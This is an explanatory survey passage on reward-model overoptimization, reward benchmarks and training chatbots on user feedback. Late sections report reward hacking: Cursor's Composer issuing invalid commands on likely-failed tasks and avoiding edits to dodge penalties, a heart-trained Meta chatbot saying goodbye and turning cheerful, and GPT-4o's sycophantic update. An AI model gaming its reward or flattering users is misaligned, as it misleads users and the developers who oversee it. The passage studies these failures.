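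Chatbots optimized against larger proxies reached higher gold scores and lost less afterward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for a similar gain, so the same d doesn't mean the same amount of optimization for both methods.

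The gold reward is itself a reward model, so these curves show only how the proxy departs from it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure another source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels and what people want. This gap includes cases in which human labelers choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked.

### Later work on the curves

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

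Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not describe the effect with a simple formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain can be at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of d and ln(1 + 2pM))

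M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request. The limit from d exists because a chatbot that stays close to its starting point can be only slightly selective. The limit from M exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. At most, the data can support picking the best of those answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

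Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The same trend appeared when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

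If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that the safe distance grows with the logarithm of M, so a developer with little preference data should stop early. But the formula does not give the exact stopping point. The team located each peak from the gold score, which a developer does not have, and has not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a chatbot.

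### Forecasting the human gain before training

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use real human ratings to forecast the gain before any optimization takes place. Their method, PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), needs a collection of outputs that each have a proxy score and at least two human ratings. It imagines optimization as a change in how much each output counts:

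1. Start with equal weights, so that every output counts the same.
2. Multiply each output's weight by e^(t × proxy score), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. With t = 0.5, an output that scores one point higher than another counts 1.65 times as much.
3. Calculate d, the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. A larger t gives a larger d.
4. Calculate the average human rating with the new weights. Its increase over the ordinary average is the human gain.

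This is an idealized form of optimization, because no other set of weights at the same distance has a higher average proxy score. Choi and colleagues prove that, when d is small,

human gain ≈ A√d + Bd

The formula has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n sampling, with B in place of −β. Gao and colleagues fitted their constants to the results of optimization, whereas PACE calculates A and B from ratings collected beforehand. Let Z be the proxy score in standard deviations from its average, and J the human rating minus its average. Then

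A = √2 × average of (J × Z)

B = average of (J × Z²) − ⅔ × average of (J × Z) × average of Z³

A measures how strongly human ratings rise with the proxy score overall. It equals √2 times the correlation between the two times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B measures how the gain curves as optimization concentrates on high scores. It tends to be negative when the lowest-scoring outputs are much worse than average but the highest-scoring ones are only slightly better. The last part of the formula corrects for skew in the proxy scores.

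One of their examples uses Skywork, a reward model, to score 1,600 summaries of news articles. People had rated the summaries for coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and for consistency with the facts in the article. The results below are for d = 0.10, where √d is 0.316.

| | Coherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| A√d | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| Bd | 0.001 | −0.020 |
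| Gain from the formula | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| Measured gain | 0.080 | 0.067 |

Consistency improves less than coherence, although it should improve slightly more based on A alone, because Skywork's highest scores are a weaker guide to consistency than its scores overall. The difference would be hard to see with milder optimization. At d = 0.01, the formula gives 0.026 for coherence and 0.025 for consistency. The values of A and B come from all 1,600 summaries, including those used to measure the gains, so the example illustrates the formula but doesn't test it.

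To test the predictions, Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from a random 30% of the outputs, predicted the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this 50 times for each proxy and set of ratings. In three of the four settings, one human rater's scores served as the proxy and the other raters' scores measured quality. The table shows results at d = 0.10. The rating scales differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

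| Outputs and source of the proxy score | Average gain | Average error using A | Average error using A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| News summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Adding B reduced the average error in every setting, though barely for stories. Another forecast used only how widely the human ratings and proxy scores varied, ignoring whether they were correlated. With GPT-4o as the proxy, this forecast's error was 0.151, more than twice the error from predicting no gain.

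Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can never go down, made forecasts about as accurate as PACE's with the same data. The held-out outputs could come from the same articles and systems as the outputs used for calibration, so the tests do not show how accurate the forecasts would be for new kinds of requests.

Choi and colleagues also compared the idealized gain with a trained model's gain. They used Skywork's scores to choose the better and worse answers for 968 training pairs, then trained a small Qwen model on these pairs three times. A separate reward model, rather than people, measured quality. At an average d of about 0.04, the gain was 0.021 from training and 0.042 from idealized reweighting.

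PACE's forecasts of the gain from training were off by 0.017 on average, only slightly better than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain. The team estimated the actual gain by reweighting a fixed set of 32 answers to each request according to how likely the trained model was to give them, rather than by scoring newly written answers.

The forecasts are also limited to very mild optimization. Choi and colleagues chose d = 0.10 as the upper limit for their main tests, and even keeping the better of two answers usually exceeds it. They warn that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off, and does not predict when, or whether, quality will fall. A developer can therefore use PACE to judge whether a little optimization is likely to help people, but not to find the point at which more would harm them.

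### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores predict how useful a reward model will be. Its benchmark has 1,865 requests. About 70% are previously unreleased requests that people wrote to chatbots. For most requests, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%.

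The benchmark covers six areas, and the team checked the answers differently in each:

- For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was correct.
- For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checked whether the answer complied.
- For math, the team used majority voting among answers and then checked every case by hand.
- For safety, GPT-4o applied written rubrics about when a chatbot should comply or refuse, and people checked the results.
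- For focus, a language model slightly changed the request to produce answers that missed the point of the original.
- For ties, the team wrote questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow."

On the tie questions, every right answer should score above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Otherwise, training could do more to make the chatbot favor one right answer over another, such as "red" over "green", than to make it answer correctly.

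Malik and colleagues report a highest score of 84.1%. The table shows four of the leading models in their results, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Reward V2 8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 86.2 |
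| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 83.7 |

A good average score doesn't guarantee agreement with people's tastes. INF-ORM did well here, but its scores matched people's preferences only weakly on Jiang and colleagues' open-ended requests. RewardBench 2 deliberately tests answers that are clearly right or wrong, so it provides little evidence about personal preferences.

Malik and colleagues first checked whether benchmark scores predict practical results by using 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, in areas such as math, coding and factual knowledge. Each reward model picked one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

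The team then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on preference pairs averaged 60.3. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models about as good as the one trained on preference pairs, so a higher benchmark score made little difference beyond a modest level.

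Some top-scoring reward models did much worse when used to train a language model. Their developers had built them from a different version of the language model than the one being trained, or had trained them on different kinds of requests. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model, rather than use the reward model itself.

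Other benchmarks also predicted results well for best-of-n sampling but poorly for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Accuracy depends only on how a reward ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward gives three bicycle advertisements scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, the ranking may be perfect, but the scores give the training algorithm almost no signal to favor one over another.

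Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the scores across answers that the chatbot is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

By this formula, cutting the variance to one-eighth doubles the minimum training time. The variance depends on the chatbot as well as the reward, since a reward may clearly separate one chatbot's typical answers but give another's nearly equal scores. A reward model can therefore suit one chatbot and not another, which may partly explain Malik and colleagues' training results.

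Best-of-n behaves differently because it only picks the highest-scoring response. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice for it, however close together the reward's scores are.

To test the theory, the team used one reward model as the gold reward and trained five proxies on its preferences, varying how much of the proxies' data came from the chatbot they would later train. The team also made a compressed copy of the gold reward, which ranked all answers in the same order but gave them more similar scores. Before comparing the rewards, the team put them all on a common scale.

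| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers | Accuracy on existing answers from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of data from the chatbot | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, none | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

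The compressed gold reward improved the chatbot more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Early in training, one proxy raised the gold score faster than the gold reward itself did. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training the gold score leveled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

After one pass through the training data, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, which included a perfectly accurate reward that the team had deliberately made ineffective for training. A measure that combined variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In a separate test of four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own scores, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best chatbot.

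These results also show a weakness of a common kind of benchmark, which tests a reward on answers from other models. The proxy trained on none of the chatbot's answers was the most accurate of the five on the dataset's answers, but the least accurate on the answers it had to score when used as the reward in training.

### How much the remedies help

Many developers limit how far training moves a chatbot from its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the distance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the chatbot stop changing sooner, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

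Stopping early helps only if a developer knows when to stop, and the proxy score can't show this because it keeps rising. A developer could save several versions of the chatbot during training and ask people to compare them, but neighboring versions near the peak in quality are almost equally good. A study needs about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting that 55% of people prefer one version.

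**Fresh labels during training.** Developers can pause training, collect preferences on the chatbot's new answers, and train a new reward model before continuing. Using their reinforcement-learning formula, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into k equal rounds would raise the final gold score by

β × √d × ln k

Two rounds would add 0.69 × β√d, and four rounds would add twice that. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the team did not test it.

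Razin and colleagues' proxies provide some evidence for the idea. Using the chatbot's own answers for all the preference data raised accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on the dataset's answers from 76.2% to 63.0%. Using them for 75% of the data raised accuracy on the chatbot's answers almost as much, to 65.6%, and lowered accuracy on the dataset's answers by only 3 points. The team collected the labels from the gold reward model, and only once, before training began, so the experiment does not show how much repeated human labeling would help.

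An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, so a bad answer has to be overrated by more than one model to score well. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimization, and cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The benefit depends on how similar the models' errors are. If k reward models have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between them, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error to

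ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

times that of a single model. With four models and unrelated errors, this is 25%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 62.5%, and even an unlimited number of models could not bring it below 50%. Reward models that learned from the same preference data will probably share many errors, including any that the original raters made.

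## Does users' behavior confirm what the reward says they want?

Most tests of overoptimization use another model in place of the user. Once a system is released, developers can also look at what its users do. The bicycle seller might give a draft advertisement a thumbs up, rewrite half of it, reword the request, or come back a week later for help selling a sofa. Such signals cost much less to collect than paid ratings, and several companies train on them.

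| Signal | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up, thumbs down or heart | The user liked or disliked the answer | Few users click, and many do so before they have acted on the answer |
| Accepted suggestion | It looked good enough to keep | The user may delete it later |
| Edit | Which parts the user wanted to change | An untouched answer may be perfect or abandoned |
| Rephrased request | The first answer missed something | The user may have changed their mind |
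| Return visit | The system seems worth using again | People also return out of habit or loneliness |

### Who responds, and when

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs up and 5% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down, the developer receives 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. Approval looks like 44% when it is really 80%. In general,

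observed approval = q × r₊ / (q × r₊ + (1 − q) × r₋)

where q is the true share of satisfied users, and r₊ and r₋ are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who click.

A developer who knew both response rates could correct the bias by dividing each count by its rate, which gives 800 (8/0.01) and 200 (10/0.05). *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) presents a statistical method for when the developer knows the rates only roughly and they vary by topic. In a test that simulated which users responded, the method's estimates came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true average quality. Real users may click for other reasons, which could make the bias harder to correct.

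The bias matters less when a developer compares two versions of a chatbot with the same response rates, but training can change those rates. If a friendlier tone raises r₊ from 1% to 1.5%, observed approval rises from 44% to 55% even though no more users are satisfied.

Written reactions are also lopsided. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. About 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The other 82% contained no explicit feedback, as satisfied users mostly just move on to their next request.

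In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback, which may explain part of the difference. A developer who collects feedback this way will get the most from users who had to keep trying.

### Can a language model predict what people will do?

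A new app has no users to observe, so its developers might ask a language model to guess how people would react. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) compared such guesses with records from four digital health studies. In three, an app helped people prepare to quit smoking by choosing persuasive messages, activities or feedback from a human coach. In the fourth, an app suggested coping challenges for mental well-being.

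The language model predicted the reward after a given action for a hypothetical user in a particular state, such as someone who is confident about quitting but sees little need to prepare. For the smoking apps, the reward depended on how much effort people said they put into an activity, so these records of "behavior" are partly self-ratings. For the fourth app, the reward depended mainly on whether people completed the challenge.

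Albers and colleagues measured the mean L1 error, which is the average absolute difference between two rewards:

mean L1 error = the average over all states s and actions a of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|

R̂ is the average reward in the model's guesses, and R is the average in the real records. If the real averages for three combinations are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 and the model's are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, the errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.17. The team compared the models with three baselines:

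- **Mean reward.** This predicts the same reward for every state and action. In the example, predicting 0.1 each time gives an error of 0.20, so the language model is only slightly better.
- **Human guesses.** People read the same kind of description as the models and predicted the reward.
- **A subset of the real data.** This shows how many real observations a developer would need to do better than guessing.

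The best language models were usually more accurate than guessing the mean reward and about as accurate as the human guessers, but the results varied by study. Almost every model beat the simple baselines for feedback from a coach, but only one did for persuasive messages, where the human guesses were also less accurate than the mean reward. Llama-3.3-70B was usually among the best of the five models, though no model was best in every study.

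Between 40 and 200 real observations per action were enough to outperform every model and the human guessers. The comparison favors the real data somewhat, because those observations came from the same records as the reference. More guesses did not make the models as accurate as the real data, since their error hardly fell after about 200 guesses per action. Extra guesses average out random variation but don't correct a model's consistent errors about people.

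An inaccurate reward can still lead to good choices. For example, guesses that are all too high by the same amount still rank the best action first. In a simulation built from the real records, a policy trained on Llama-3.3-70B's guesses about coach feedback did almost as well as the best possible policy. For the coping challenges, Llama-3.3-70B was the only model whose policy beat one that ignored how users would react.

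All five models are now old, and stronger ones might do much better. Albers and colleagues doubt this because the best of the five already matched human guessers, but a model could guess better than people do. Comparing its guesses with the real data shows how much room there was to improve.

### How noisy is feedback in chat logs?

Developers who have users must first find the feedback in users' messages. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback.

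Some of the feedback also favors the wrong behavior. The team found users praising chatbots for complying with inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage further harmful answers. Peng and colleagues found users complaining about correct refusals.

Relabeling a few of those complaints had a large effect. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on about 186,000 reactions from WildChat and relabeled 572 in which a user had objected to a justified refusal. The smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring refusals of harmful requests rose from 28.5% to 90.4%. Its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the relabeling also made it favor unnecessary refusals more often.

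Their larger reward model predicted human preferences about as well as conventional ones, scoring 62.5% on a standard test where the best of eight others scored 64.6%. It was better than the others at predicting which answers users would accept or reject, but the same procedure had labeled both its training data and the data for this second test, which gave it an advantage over reward models trained on other data.

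Liu and colleagues also tried to use the content of complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint, and the team trained small models on the results. Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on a test of short questions when trained on rewrites that used complaints from WildChat, compared with 6.38 when trained on rewrites from scratch. On longer, more detailed requests, the rewrites that used complaints led to a lower score, 23.4 compared with 28.0. The team concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal.

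Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They created 2,000 faulty answers by planting four kinds of error, one at a time, in each of 500 good answers. One kind left out an essential detail, such as the condition in a database command, so that the command would erase every user. Two models then revised the answers with and without simulated feedback. The team repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check whether each revision fixed the problem and, separately, choose the better of the two revisions.

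| Answers | Model that revised them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer when only feedback led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback improved the answer every time, but the judge often failed to choose the improved answer. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their reward model preferred rewrites that used the complaint in only 19% of cases when given the original request alone, and in 48% when also given the complaint. Without the complaint, a judge may not detect that a rewrite has fixed the problem.

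The evidence is stronger for planted errors than for real complaints. People who checked whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed well with Gemini on planted errors (Cohen's kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24), so the 34% figure is uncertain. The judge could also declare a tie.

Before the test with real complaints, the team filtered out those that applied only to the person who made them, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. About half of the feedback fell into this group. Such feedback is noise for a developer who wants one chatbot for everyone, but it supplies what the user's original instruction left out.

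### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions and tested it on the public (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The training used the heart that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot, which only about 0.1% of messages receive. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use of the service. When the share of a new user's first-day messages that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay, since people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it.

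The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. None of those versions had been trained directly on the heart reward, so the correlation did not show what would happen if one were.

Three new versions were then trained on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They differed only in how much weight hearts received, and each answered about a million live prompts.

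| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the middle version runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. It is probably too narrow because one person can send many prompts.

The chatbot had learned to say goodbye because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart. People often left one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

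Goodbyes account for little of the increase in hearts, though. If messages with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total, far less than the 28% increase observed. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and that the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The experiment does not establish that the chatbot served people better, and the team did not report whether more of them came back.

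### Training on accepted code

Programmers react to an assistant's work by keeping it or throwing it away. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the next edit as people type, and they press Tab to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

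0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting something only when p is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer.

According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described a more ambitious version in March 2026. Its Composer model writes and edits code on request. The company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in live tests the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. Answers also arrived 10.3% faster, which alone may have improved users' mood.

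Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its reward. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor began counting invalid commands as failures, and it changed the reward after monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits.

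### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's tests.

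The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs data contributed.

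Offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In live tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. These live tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so OpenAI judged the model partly by a signal used to train it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

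OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to The Decoder, a technology news site summarizing a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that the model was too sycophantic. The site also reports that this version won the live tests because users came back more often.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when live tests look good.

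The next major model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%, according to VentureBeat. Many users found the less effusive style jarring. A developer who relied on their immediate reactions might have reversed the correction.

### Is behavior better evidence than ratings?

Users' behavior may be better evidence than paid raters' approval because users, unlike raters, have to make the code work. Jackson and colleagues argue that this makes cheating harder to get away with, because people who are trying to get something done will object, and their objections reveal the flaw. But in its own account of the clarifying questions, Cursor credits monitoring, not complaints, with exposing the problem. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish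 that the reward captures what users want.

Critics object that training on users' reactions rewards whatever pleases them at the time. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training on simulated user feedback can produce harmful behavior aimed at particular users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for related patterns in more than 500,000 real interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated. A language model flagged conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or telling the user whether to leave a partner. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The data include only people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

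Thumbs and hearts are weak behavioral evidence. Clicking one takes almost no effort and usually happens before the user sees the consequences, so it has the same weakness as a satisfaction rating. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, returns revealed that the chatbot was misleading, but the first ratings did not. Returning a product, like deleting a piece of code, reflects what the user has since learned.

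Return visits come after the first conversation, but a later signal isn't always a better one. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes research by OpenAI and MIT, including a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a developer can't assume that someone who keeps coming back is better off.

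Waiting also helps only if the user discovers the mistake. Ratings in the Claude data were well below average when the conversation showed that someone had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. Similarly, a code edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in a program, and count as a success, for years.
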